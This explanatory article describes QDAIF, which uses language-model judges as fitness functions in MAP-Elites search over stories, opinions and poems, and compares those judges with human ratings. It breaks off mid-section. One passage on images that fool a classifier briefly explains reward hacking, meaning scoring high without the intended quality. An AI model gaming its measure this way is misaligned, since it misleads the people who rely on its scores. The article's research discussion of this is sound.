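# AI feedback as a fitness function for open-ended text generation, and where it departs from human judgement

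## Background: why a search for texts needs a score

Open-ended text generation means writing texts for which there is no single right answer, such as stories, poems, reviews and opinion pieces. A computer can treat it as a search. A program produces candidate texts, gives each a numerical score for quality, discards those with low scores and makes new candidates from the rest. For a long time, the score had to come from a formula, a person or a model built for one narrow task. Since about 2022, researchers have also used a general language model, which is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. This kind of evaluation is called AI feedback, and the model that supplies it is called the judge.

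*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), by researchers at CarperAI, Aleph Alpha, the University of British Columbia and several other institutions, introduced QDAIF, a search method in which a language model scores both how good a text is and what sort of text it is. Whether such scores can replace the judgement of human readers is disputed, and much of the dispute is about how a search uses the scores.

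### What a fitness function does

The vocabulary comes from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows its procedures from natural selection. Mouret and Clune (2015) define the terms in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. A solution's fitness is its performance, and the fitness function is the equation or simulation that returns this value. New solutions come from mutation, which randomly changes an existing solution, or from crossover, which mixes portions of two parents. Solutions with higher fitness usually get more chances to produce offspring.

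An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each candidate, not the formula behind the score or the slope that shows which direction improves it. Almost anything that outputs a number can therefore supply the score, such as a stopwatch, a physics simulator or a neural network. This later made it easy to use a language model for the same purpose. It also means that the algorithm has no independent way to detect when the score is a poor guide.

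A search guided by a score can fail even where everything is measurable. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, evolved controllers for simulated wheeled robots and rewarded each robot for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. The mazes had corridors that came near the goal and then stopped at a wall. A robot in such a dead end scores well but has to score worse before it can get any further, which researchers call deception. In the two harder mazes, many evolutionary runs that used only this reward never found a way through.

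The designer of a maze can replace straight-line distance to the goal with the length of the shortest drivable path, but nobody has an equivalent measure for a short story. One task in the QDAIF experiments is to write a story about a spy and a politician. A program can check that both words occur, that the text has a certain length and that the spelling is sound, but a page that repeats the two words in correctly spelled nonsense would pass. More rules could exclude that page, but other bad pages would satisfy the new rules. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in engineering, where users keep adding terms to a cost function and rerunning the optimiser until the result is acceptable. In creative writing, attributes other than quality are also hard to measure. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* gives the example of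 genre, since a robust hand-written rule for telling a romance from a horror story is very hard to write.

### Many good texts instead of one

Someone who asks for a story may well prefer ten different ones to choose from, but an ordinary optimiser is badly suited to providing them because it tends to converge on one answer or a few. By contrast, Pugh and colleagues describe the hope behind open-ended search as an endless procession of artifacts, each interesting in its own way, with no final target.

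Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, drops the objective and rewards candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. In some deceptive mazes, it reaches the goal more reliably than a search that aims for the goal. But Pugh and colleagues point out that it provides no way to state in advance what is good and what is bad. This seems a serious drawback for text, since strings of unusual words are novel too.

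Quality-diversity search looks for many solutions that differ in chosen ways, each as good as possible of its kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines this formally. Let X be the space of possible solutions. A fitness function f gives each solution x a number f(x), and a descriptor function d gives it a position d(x) in a space of features. For every position z in that feature space, the search tries to find the x with d(x) = z whose f(x) is highest. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain more plainly that the fitness value measures how well a solution solves the problem, and the descriptor records how it does so.

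The two functions measure different things, and a text search needs both. For film reviews, d might measure how positive a review is and f how good it is as a review. A scathing review and a glowing one then never compete with each other. At the end, a person can choose from the collection by taste, which Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues count among the attractions of the approach. For a story or a poem, this seems to bring back human judgement, but only late in the process, because the reader chooses only among texts already selected using the fitness function.

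Quality-diversity search is open-ended only in a limited sense, because people fix the features beforehand. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) still describes them as set by expert users. The search can find unexpected solutions at a given position, but it cannot identify other kinds of difference that would have been more interesting.

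### MAP-Elites on five bins

QDAIF builds on MAP-Elites, the simplest common way to run such a search, which Mouret and Clune presented in 2015. MAP-Elites divides the feature space into a grid called the archive. Each cell, or bin, holds at most one solution, the best found so far for that bin, which is called its elite.

Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a May 2023 blog post that preceded the QDAIF paper, applied the algorithm to reviews of the action film *Die Hard*, arranged from negative to positive. An invented example with a row of five bins illustrates the procedure. A judge gives each review two scores from 0 to 1, one for sentiment, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive, and a fitness score for quality. The search has been running for a while, and bin 4 is still empty.

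| Bin | Sentiment score | Elite's fitness score before | Elite's fitness score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very negative | 0 to 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2, negative | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3, neutral | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 4, positive | 0.6 to 0.8 | empty | empty |
| 5, very positive | 0.8 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| QD score | | 2.45 | 2.67 |

In each iteration, the program first picks a parent at random from the filled bins. Suppose it picks bin 2, whose elite complains that the film is too long. The program varies this text, for instance by showing it to a language model with a few other reviews and having the model write another like them. The offspring keeps the complaint and adds some praise for the villain. The judge gives it a sentiment score of 0.48 and a fitness score of 0.62.

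The offspring's sentiment score places it in bin 3, where the current elite has a fitness score of 0.40. The offspring's fitness score is higher, at 0.62, so the algorithm puts it in the bin and discards the old text. Had the offspring scored 0.35, the algorithm would have discarded the offspring. The parent stays in bin 2 either way, since the algorithm compares a new text only with the elite in the same bin. Then the next iteration starts.

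The search is designed so that a mildly negative review can lead to a better neutral one. Mouret and Clune argue that work on one bin helps the others, because the path to a good solution in one bin often passes through solutions in other bins. They also say that a bin may stay empty either because no solution with those features exists or because the search has failed to find one. A tall, very light robot may be physically impossible, but a moderately positive film review is clearly possible, so the gap in bin 4 would be a failure of the search.

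The QD score in the last row of the table, a measure that Pugh and colleagues helped to establish, sums up an archive in one number. With t bins, and with Q_i standing for the highest fitness found in bin i, it is

QD score = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_t,

where an empty bin counts as 0. Before the replacement the sum is 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0 + 0.80 = 2.45. Afterwards it is 0.70 + 0.55 + 0.62 + 0 + 0.80 = 2.67, a gain of 0.22. The highest possible value is 5.

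The QD score combines quality and diversity in one number, so a change in the score doesn't show which of them changed. If the next offspring were a weak review with a fitness of 0.30 that landed in bin 4, the QD score would rise by 0.30, more than it gained from the much better text in bin 3. An archive can also fill every bin and still score low. On the easiest of their mazes, Pugh and colleagues used 1,024 bins with a top fitness of 1,000 each, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most of the 20 runs in which MAP-Elites sorted robots by the directions they faced came close. Three reached only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, although each had filled every bin, because many of the bins held robots that never left the trap around the starting point.

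Pugh and colleagues used the straight-line distance to guide their search, but computed the QD score afterwards from the drivable distance, which no algorithm had access to during the run. That score would have exposed a search that had merely exploited the weakness of the straight-line distance. This precaution matters a good deal for texts. In the QDAIF experiments, the same judge's scores guide the search and make up the QD score, so the outside check has to come from a human QD score, computed from people's ratings and labels.

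The replacement rule has its own weakness, which *Discrete Gene Crossover* does not discuss but *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) does. When scores contain random error, an algorithm that always keeps the top scorer favours lucky solutions over better ones. In the example, suppose the neutral review's true worth was 0.38 and the judge gave it 0.62 by accident. The review would keep its place in bin 3 over any later review accurately scored at 0.55. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be one inflated by error, and the risk grows as the search tries more candidates.

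### Where scores came from before language models

The first measures were hand-coded, and they work in engineering. Mouret and Clune's examples are a robot scored on its speed, with height and weight as features, and a chess program scored on its winning percentage, with aggressiveness and speed of play as features. An instrument or a few lines of code can measure all of these.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved images by picking the ones they liked, and EndlessForms, which Clune and Lipson presented in 2011, let people do the same with three-dimensional objects. The fitness function in both cases is human taste, so there is no separate score to compare with human judgement. But people are too slow for searches that need millions of evaluations. In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune later evolved objects like those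 on EndlessForms automatically, using 2.5 million evaluations in each of two long runs. At ten seconds per object and eight hours a day, one person would need well over two years to evaluate the objects in a single run.

Lehman and colleagues did not need that person because they were extending the Innovation Engine, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune built in 2015 to automate what Picbreeder's visitors did. It combined MAP-Elites with a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Each category became a bin, and an evolved image's fitness in the banana bin, for example, was the network's confidence that the image showed a banana. Many of the results resembled creative depictions of real things, and they won an award at a competitive university art show.

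In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) also used MAP-Elites with an ImageNet classifier and obtained images that the classifier labelled with high confidence but people could not recognise at all. The magazine Nautilus reported one example with a confidence of at least 99.6 per cent. A high classifier score could therefore belong to an award-winning picture or a meaningless pattern, and only a person looking at the picture could tell which. The unrecognisable images are an early example of what is now usually called reward hacking, which means scoring high on a measure without having the quality that the measure stands for.

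In less extreme cases, people and the classifier partly agreed. Lehman and colleagues asked 23 people 20 questions about their evolved objects. Each question named a category and showed three pictures: an object that the network assigned to the category with a confidence above 0.95, one with a confidence near 0.2, and a distractor that the network confidently placed in another category. People ranked both of the first two significantly above the distractor, which was not the favourite in any question. This is decent evidence that the network's labels meant something to people. It is weaker evidence that people shared the network's judgement of how well an object fitted its category, because the study reports no significant difference between the 0.95 object and the 0.2 object, and a search has to compare candidates by degree. Other features could also change the score. Letting the background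 colour evolve raised the network's confidence significantly, and showing several bananas instead of one seems to have raised it too.

Other learned scores followed. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* mentions surrogate models, which Gaier and colleagues brought into quality-diversity search in 2017. A surrogate is a statistical model that learns from past evaluations to predict the fitness of new candidates, so fewer of them need demanding tests. It needs training data from its own narrow domain. In 2021 Fontaine and Nikolaidis used CLIP, a network that relates pictures to written descriptions, to search for faces that matched a phrase such as "A person with red hair". Users could then state the aim in ordinary words, but the candidates were images rather than text.

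AI feedback on text arrived with language models that could follow instructions. In Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022), a language model criticises and revises answers and chooses between them, and the developers use the results to train a model to be more helpful and harmless. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model evaluates its own output and rewrites it over several rounds. Both rely on the idea that a model can often recognise a good text more easily than it can write one. In May 2023, the CarperAI and Aleph Alpha researchers used such a model in MAP-Elites, where its evaluations decide which texts are kept.

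## How QDAIF turns a model's answers into scores

QDAIF keeps the MAP-Elites loop and uses language models for two parts of it. A generator model writes the candidate texts, and a judge model answers a few short questions about each one. The program turns the judge's answers into a fitness score and a place in the archive.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* applies this to two main writing tasks. The Opinions task produces short statements about eating vegetables and plant-based foods, and its archive arranges them from negative to positive. The Stories task produces very short stories about a suspicious spy and a rich politician. One archive arranges them from horror to romance, another from tragic to happy endings, and a two-dimensional archive uses both scales. A separate poetry experiment uses a different judge and a different kind of score. The code is public in OpenELM, a software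 library for evolutionary search with language models.

### The generator and the judge

The generator for Opinions and Stories is luminous-base, a model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Aleph Alpha trained it on about 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from text in five European languages. The model continues a given text by repeatedly estimating which token is likely to come next, until the program stops it.

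The judge has 70 billion parameters and comes from the same family of models. The researchers fine-tuned it to follow instructions by training it further on a large collection of tasks paired with suitable answers. After this, its accuracy on SST-2, a standard test of telling positive sentences from negative ones, rose from 60 to 96 per cent. On ANLI, a standard test of deciding whether one statement follows from another, it rose from 34 per cent, close to guessing, to 58 per cent.

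The SST-2 result is encouraging for the sentiment score, although the fine-tuning data included other examples from the same test. Neither result is much help in judging the fitness score, because neither test involves telling a good story from a bad one.

### How the search produces new texts

The archive starts empty, so the program has nothing to vary. With seeded initialisation, it starts from three texts that the researchers wrote by hand to cover a range of features. The range is easier to see for Opinions than for Stories. One Opinions seed recommends vegetables for their nutrients, one complains about the taste and prefers meat and ice cream, and one declares no opinion. The Stories seeds are all tales of intrigue, including one about a spy who goes to a party to investigate his host, and none is a love story.

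With zero-shot initialisation, the generator writes texts from a request that contains no examples. Ten of these texts form the first pool of examples. This saves the work of writing seed texts and prevents their style from influencing the search. But the early texts often contain stray titles and web addresses, and a text with such a fault can become an example for later ones.

The program makes new texts with LMX, the method described in *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023). LMX joins several existing texts into one prompt and lets the model continue. A model trained to predict the next token tends to continue a pattern, so after three short stories about a spy and a politician it usually writes a fourth. QDAIF introduces each example with the same line, which announces a random story about the two characters, and repeats that line after the third story for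 the generator to continue.

Meyerson and colleagues write variation in general as

x ~ g(X),

where X is the set of parents, g is the operator that varies them and x is a child drawn at random from the results that g makes possible. With one parent the operation is mutation, and with more than one it is crossover. Conventional crossover works for strings of numbers but would splice two stories into nonsense. Language model crossover is closer to a family of methods known as estimation of distribution algorithms. These fit a statistical model to good solutions and then draw new ones from it. Here the generator does something similar in a single pass over the prompt, without any further training.

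The generator works only from the three examples, without a score or a description of what makes a text good. The judge influences its writing indirectly, by determining which texts stay in the archive and can serve as examples. If the judge gives high scores to texts with a particular fault, the generator can repeat that fault.

The program draws the three examples from the current elites once the archive holds enough of them. It sets the generator's temperature, which controls how often less likely tokens appear, to 0.8, slightly below the neutral value of 1. Opinions are limited to 50 tokens and stories to 100, so a story must be well under 100 words long.

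The researchers also tested a slower variant called LMX-Replace. For every text in the archive, the program stores the three examples used to generate it. Suppose texts B, C and D were the examples for text A. When the program later picks A as the parent, it keeps two of these, say B and D, and replaces C with another text, E, from a pool. The next prompt contains B, E and D. Text A need not appear in it, so the set of examples, rather than a single text, evolves from step to step. After each successful addition to the archive, the program refills the pool with the three fittest texts from every bin, at most 60 in an archive of 20 bins. To do this, it keeps up to 100 texts per bin.

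A run lasts 2,000 iterations, or 5,000 with the two-dimensional archive, including the first 50 for initialisation. Each iteration produces one new text. The judge answers two questions about each text in runs with a one-dimensional archive and three in runs with the two-dimensional archive, giving 4,000 and 15,000 answers per run respectively. The researchers repeated each main run with five different random starting points.

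### From token probabilities to scores

The judge's prompt contains an instruction, the text to evaluate and an empty space for the response. The standard version includes no examples of good evaluations. The prompt also leaves out the parents and the current elite, so the judge evaluates each text alone and the program then compares the scores.

| Score | What the researchers ask the judge | Permitted answers |
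|---|---|---|
| Opinions, fitness | Is the text closely related to someone explaining whether they like vegetables and plant-based foods? | yes, no |
| Opinions, sentiment | What is the sentiment of the opinion? | positive, negative |
| Stories, fitness | Does the text contain a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician? | yes, no |
| Stories, genre | What is the genre of the story? | horror, romance |
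| Stories, ending | Does the protagonist succeed and live happily, or fail and leave the world or the characters doomed? | happy ending, tragedy |

In the fitness question for Opinions, the researchers ask only whether the text is on topic, so a clumsy or repetitive statement can score as high as a well-written one. For Stories, they explain in the prompt that a high-quality story has good flow and an interesting plot, and doesn't repeat similar sentences or include titles and web addresses. That definition is much closer to what a reader would call quality. But the judge still gives one answer to the whole list, so a low score doesn't show whether the plot was dull or the politician was missing.

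If the judge simply wrote "yes" or "no", fitness would have only two values. Most passable texts would tie, and the program would have no basis for replacing one with another. QDAIF therefore uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words before it writes anything. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a quality estimate based on the logarithm of the probability of one answer against the other. Aleph Alpha's blog post of the same name, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, describes a normalised probability of one of the answers. Written out for a text x, this gives the fitness score

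f(x) = p(yes | x) / [p(yes | x) + p(no | x)],

where p(yes | x) is the probability that the judge's answer to the question about x is "yes". The sentiment score has the same form:

s(x) = p(positive | x) / [p(positive | x) + p(negative | x)].

Both scores lie between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means the two answers are equally likely. The genre and ending scores work the same way with their own pairs of answers.

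Software for language models usually returns the logarithms of probabilities. With d as the difference between the two logarithms,

d = ln p(yes | x) − ln p(no | x),

the fitness score becomes

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The quantity d is called the log-odds. A log-odds of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a log-odds of 3 gives about 0.953 and a log-odds of 6 gives about 0.998, so two texts near the top of the scale may have nearly identical scores even when their log-odds are far apart.

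This compression affects the QD score, where raising an elite from 0.50 to 0.95 counts ten times as much as raising another from 0.953 to 0.998. It also affects the bins, because the program divides the sentiment scale at fixed points. It does not affect the choice between two texts in the same bin, because the text with the higher log-odds always has the higher score.

Normalisation also discards the probability of every answer except the permitted pair. For a spy thriller that is neither horror nor romance, a judge might give "horror" a probability of 0.02 and "romance" 0.01, with nearly all the rest on "thriller". Its genre score, counting towards romance, would be 0.01 / 0.03, or about 0.33. A story that mixed the two genres, with probabilities of 0.60 for horror and 0.30 for romance, would also score 0.33, so the two stories would compete for the same bin. The seeds for Stories are neutral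 spy tales like this one, so the problem is probably common in the middle of the genre archive.

The fitness score measures how strongly the judge favours "yes" over "no", so it shouldn't be read as a mark out of one for the story's quality. A conventional story that is clearly competent may rightly get 0.99, while a much more original one may get 0.80 because it is less obviously a proper story. In the Innovation Engine, the ImageNet classifier's confidence was the same kind of number.

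The earliest version of QDAIF did not use a question for quality at all. In the *Die Hard* experiment described in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the blog post, fitness came from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The program computed the embedding a of a generated review and the embedding b of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". The fitness score was their cosine similarity,

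cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. The judge's word probabilities supplied only the position in the archive. This measure rewards a text for resembling the description of a review, which is a different thing from being a good review, and the later experiments replaced it with the yes-or-no question.

### Twenty uneven bins

The program then turns the sentiment score into a position. MAP-Elites usually divides a scale into equal bins, so 20 bins would each be 0.05 wide. The researchers found that equal changes in the judge's output did not correspond to equal changes in what the texts expressed. They suspected that the judge was imperfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities did not rise in proportion to the strength of a sentiment. They therefore made the bins much narrower towards the ends of the scale.

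The scale has 21 edges that form 20 bins, numbered from 0 at the negative end to 19 at the positive end. The scale is symmetric, so each row below pairs two bins of equal width. The last column gives that width in log-odds.

| Negative side | Sentiment score | Positive side | Sentiment score | Width | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 0 | 0 to 0.005 | Bin 19 | 0.995 to 1 | 0.005 | unlimited |
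| Bin 1 | 0.005 to 0.01 | Bin 18 | 0.99 to 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| Bin 2 | 0.01 to 0.015 | Bin 17 | 0.985 to 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| Bin 3 | 0.015 to 0.02 | Bin 16 | 0.98 to 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| Bin 4 | 0.02 to 0.03 | Bin 15 | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Bin 5 | 0.03 to 0.04 | Bin 14 | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Bin 6 | 0.04 to 0.05 | Bin 13 | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Bin 7 | 0.05 to 0.10 | Bin 12 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
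| Bin 8 | 0.10 to 0.20 | Bin 11 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Bin 9 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Bin 10 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.39 |

Bins 9 and 10 cover sentiment scores from 0.20 to 0.80, which is 60 per cent of the scale, while bin 6 covers only 0.04 to 0.05. Fourteen of the 20 bins lie within 0.05 of either end of the scale, so most of the archive is for texts on which the judge strongly favours one answer.

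Bin 9 is 30 times as wide as bin 6 on the sentiment scale, but only about six times as wide in log-odds, so the uneven edges undo part of the compression that the formula introduces near 0 and 1. They don't follow the log-odds consistently, because bins 6 and 13 are narrower than the bins on either side of them. The researchers supported their choice by reading the generated texts and finding that the uneven bins better matched people's sense of the differences. A later direct comparison with even bins favoured the uneven ones for Opinions and the even ones for genre. The two-dimensional archive has ten bins on each axis and uses 11 of the same edges. Those between 0 and 0.50 are 0.005, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and the upper half mirrors them.

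A text from the appendix to *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* illustrates the whole calculation. Its speaker likes vegetables but isn't keen on eating them, prefers meat and cheese, and knows that vegetables are healthy. The text's published fitness score is 0.940, and it belongs to bin 9. The token probabilities below are invented to match both the score and the bin.

| Question | Answer | Probability | Logarithm |
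|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | yes | 0.846 | −0.167 |
| Fitness | no | 0.054 | −2.919 |
| Sentiment | positive | 0.240 | −1.427 |
| Sentiment | negative | 0.560 | −0.580 |

For fitness, "yes" and "no" have a combined probability of 0.900. The program ignores the remaining 0.100, which belongs to other words, so the fitness score is 0.846 / 0.900 = 0.940. The log-odds are −0.167 − (−2.919) = 2.752, and the second formula converts this to the same score, 0.940. For sentiment, the two answers have a combined probability of 0.800, so the score is 0.240 / 0.800 = 0.30. This is between 0.20 and 0.50, so the text goes in bin 9.

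As in ordinary MAP-Elites, the text takes bin 9 if the bin is empty or its current elite scores below 0.940. The maximum QD score is 20 for a one-dimensional archive and 100 for the two-dimensional one.

The same text would still have landed in bin 9 with a sentiment score of 0.22 or 0.48. Near the negative end, a change from 0.045 to 0.025 would move a text from bin 6 to bin 4, although few readers would expect to notice the difference. Small errors in the judge's probabilities are therefore harmless in the middle of the scale, but near the ends they can change which texts compete with each other.

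Different kinds of text can also get a sentiment score around 0.5. The hand-written seed that declares no opinion is neutral in the usual sense, while a statement that vegetables are healthy but boring expresses two definite opinions, one positive and one negative. The judge model may assign "positive" and "negative" about equal probability in both cases, and the archive has no second axis to separate them.

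### Ratings and labels in the poetry experiment

For poetry, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate each poem's quality from 1 to 10. The program directly uses the number GPT-4 writes as the fitness score. This method doesn't need the probabilities of individual words, so it works with any model that can return an answer in a fixed format.

GPT-4 also assigns each poem one of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick or hymn) and one of five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic or reflective). The combinations make an archive of 25 bins. The top rating in each bin is 10, so the highest possible QD score is 250.

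Variation works differently too. The search starts from a single seed poem, a reflective haiku about green fields under a grey sky. GPT-4 receives one parent poem at a time and is told to write a new poem inspired by it, of award-winning quality and in a different genre and tone. The researchers call this LMX-rewrite. In a second version, LMX-guided, the program picks the target genre and tone at random and names them in the instruction. A run has 200 iterations, the first 10 for initialisation.

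Even in the guided version, the program files each poem under the labels GPT-4 assigns afterwards, which don't always match the ones in the instruction. When asked for a limerick, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a poem with several five-line verses and religious imagery, then labelled it a hymn.

A rating from 1 to 10 can separate a decent poem from a superb one, with a 6 for the first and a 10 for the second, while the probability score might be a near-certain "yes" for both. But GPT-4 may use only a small part of the scale. The appendix prints ten poems as examples of different quality, and all ten received a 7, an 8 or a 9.

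The probability score is much finer than a whole-number rating. It can separate a text at 0.981 from one at 0.984, so exact ties should be rare, but such a small difference may reflect a change of wording that no reader would care about. With whole-number ratings, ties are common. Under the usual replacement rule, the first poem to receive a 9 would stay in its bin until another received a 10. The researchers therefore let a new poem with an equal rating replace the elite half the time, which keeps the search moving among poems that GPT-4 rates the same.

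The two kinds of score also differ in how much they vary by chance. The judge's probabilities for a given prompt should be the same each time, apart from tiny computing differences, because the program reads them before any words are randomly chosen. GPT-4's written rating can change from one call to the next. The researchers found that repeated ratings of the same poem differed by no more than one point. That is good consistency for a ten-point scale, but one point is half the gap between the lowest and highest ratings in the printed examples. A consistent judge can also be inaccurate, since it can repeat the same mistake every time.

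Category labels suit the five genres, which have no natural order and could not be represented on a single scale between two poles. But a label doesn't show how closely a poem fits its genre, so a perfect sonnet and a poem that only slightly resembles one go into the same bin. A poem that fits none of the five genres still has to be put in one of them. In one of the printed examples, GPT-4 labelled a three-line romantic poem as a sonnet, a form that normally has fourteen lines, and gave it 7 out of 10.

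## The case for AI feedback as a stand-in for human judgement

Defenders of AI feedback claim that it agrees with readers often enough, and at a low enough cost, to guide a search when no formula can score the texts and no person has time to. A judge that labels a three-line poem a sonnet can still be useful, because the search makes thousands of comparisons between texts and its archive improves as long as the better text usually wins.

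### Why an imperfect judge may be enough

Like Self-Refine, *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* relies on the idea that judging text is easier than writing it, a gap that Saunders and colleagues described in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022). A generator makes 100 partly random choices to write a 100-token story, and one bad choice near the start can spoil the rest. The judge only has to answer a question about the finished story.

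An invented example shows how far this can take a search. Suppose that one in 50 of the generator's stories is good, and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of the good stories and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 stories it accepts 18 of the 20 good ones and 98 of the 980 bad ones, so good stories now make up 18 out of 116, or about 16 per cent. Each round of selection multiplies the odds:

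odds after = odds before × (share of good texts accepted / share of bad texts accepted).

Here the multiplier is 9. If new stories are on average as good as the accepted stories they imitate, a second round raises the share of good ones to about 62 per cent and a third to about 94 per cent. But the calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge accepted the same kind of bad story every time, further rounds would not remove it.

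The judge's instructions are in ordinary language, so it can also measure things that are hard to put into a formula, and changing the task means rewriting a sentence. The QDAIF researchers tested the benefit by running four versions of the Opinions search with embedding similarity in place of the judge's questions. People rated only five texts from each run, but their average rating was higher with the questions in all four versions, for instance 3.2 against 1.7 out of 5 in the standard one. With embeddings, the top-scoring texts had come to resemble the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

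The hardest argument to answer is probably the time human rating would take. Comparing five methods on one writing task, with five runs per method and 2,000 texts per run, produces 50,000 texts. At one minute per text, a single reader would need more than 100 eight-hour days to rate them once. By comparison, the human study for QDAIF collected 280 ratings in total.

Defenders also expect the method to improve as language models do, since a better model can replace the old one without any change to the search. The evidence on this is mixed. When the researchers replaced the 13-billion-parameter generator with 30- and 70-billion-parameter versions on the genre task, the QD score showed no upward trend and was lowest for the largest model, but people's average rating of the stories rose from 3.43 to 3.60 and then 4.03. The stronger generators apparently wrote better stories, but the QD score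 did not reflect the improvement.

### QDAIF against simpler methods

"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" compared its method, QDAIF, with four simpler methods on the Opinions and Stories writing tasks. All five used the same generator and started from the same hand-written texts. They differed in how they chose the examples for the next prompt, and in whether the judge's scores influenced that choice.

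| Method | Examples in the prompt | Judge's scores that guide the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-Few-Shot | The same three hand-written texts every time | None |
| Shuffling-Few-Shot | The same three texts in changing order | None |
| Random-Search | Any texts from a pool that keeps everything generated so far | None |
| LMX, Quality-Only | Texts from a pool of the 100 with the highest fitness scores | Fitness |
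| QDAIF | Current elites from the archive | Fitness and position in the archive |

The judge scored every text, and the researchers computed a QD score for each method. Over five runs, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than all four alternatives on Opinions and on all three Stories archives. In separate runs on the two-dimensional Stories archive, standard QDAIF averaged 84 out of 100. An abstract of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* on the NeurIPS website makes a slightly weaker claim, of better coverage "in all but one creative writing domain".

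Random-Search did worst overall, because weak texts stayed in its pool and served as examples for more weak texts. Quality-Only selected for the same fitness score as QDAIF, yet it did not significantly beat the two methods with fixed examples, and on the genre archive it was often worse. Its texts increasingly shared phrases and style, so many of them competed for the same few bins.

Some of the differences are easy for a reader to see. In one neutral bin of the two-dimensional archive, Quality-Only's best story was about a man called Jason and had no spy, although the task asked for one. QDAIF found a more relevant story for the same bin. The judge gave the Quality-Only story a lower score, which matched its obvious fault.

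The researchers also tried methods that explicitly look for variety. One, a novelty search, used the judge's genre and ending scores to decide which texts were different enough to keep. When texts also needed a fitness score above 0.8, it came within QDAIF's range late in the runs on the two-dimensional archive. Its results varied more from run to run, and on the other archives it did not consistently beat the simpler methods. Another method, which rejected texts whose wording overlapped too much, did poorly until the researchers added the same fitness rule.

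By 2026 other researchers were using QDAIF as a baseline. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) reports a QD score of 63.3 for its method on creative writing, against 44.8 for QDAIF. Its share of filled bins was higher by almost the same proportion, 0.52 against 0.37, so the average score of a filled bin was nearly the same for both methods. The newer method found more kinds of text, but these figures give little evidence that the texts were better.

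### The poetry results

With GPT-4 as both writer and judge, QDAIF averaged a QD score of 130 out of 250 (95 per cent confidence interval 118 to 145). Asking GPT-4 for 200 poems without naming a genre or tone gave 76 (67 to 85). Rewriting the original haiku repeatedly, without building on earlier rewrites, gave 99 (72 to 117).

The researchers report that QDAIF's advantage was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.05). With only three runs per method, a one-sided test can't produce a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05, and reaches it only when every run of one method beats every run of the other. QDAIF's lead was therefore consistent across runs, but its size is uncertain.

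Most of the gain probably came from filling more bins. If the average elite was rated about 8.5, which is a guess based on the printed poems, a QD score of 130 would mean about 15 filled bins and a score of 76 about nine. On its own, GPT-4 seems to keep writing the same few kinds of poem, and even QDAIF's rewriting often failed to produce others, such as limericks.

Naming the wanted genre and tone in the prompt solves this more simply. A method called Targeted-Poems picks both at random and asks GPT-4 for a new poem of that kind, without a parent poem. It did about as well as LMX-guided, the QDAIF variant that also names a genre and tone, and both covered the 25 bins easily. With an older version of GPT-4, from April 2023, LMX-guided did better than Targeted-Poems and left only three bins empty.

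This weakens the case for evolution in poetry more than the case for AI feedback, because Targeted-Poems still needs a judge to label the poems and find the best of each kind. Evolution adds a connection to the seed poem, whose green fields and grey sky recur in later poems. A writer who starts from a draft may want that connection.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the poems and GPT-4 only evaluated them, QDAIF again beat unguided poems and repeated rewriting, this time by a wider margin. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4 favouring its own writing.

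### How often judges agree with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), the usual historical reference, compared language models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's preferences. Later work often uses a similar standard, under which a judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

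κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. If two readers agree on 90 per cent of texts and chance alone would give 50 per cent, kappa is 0.8.

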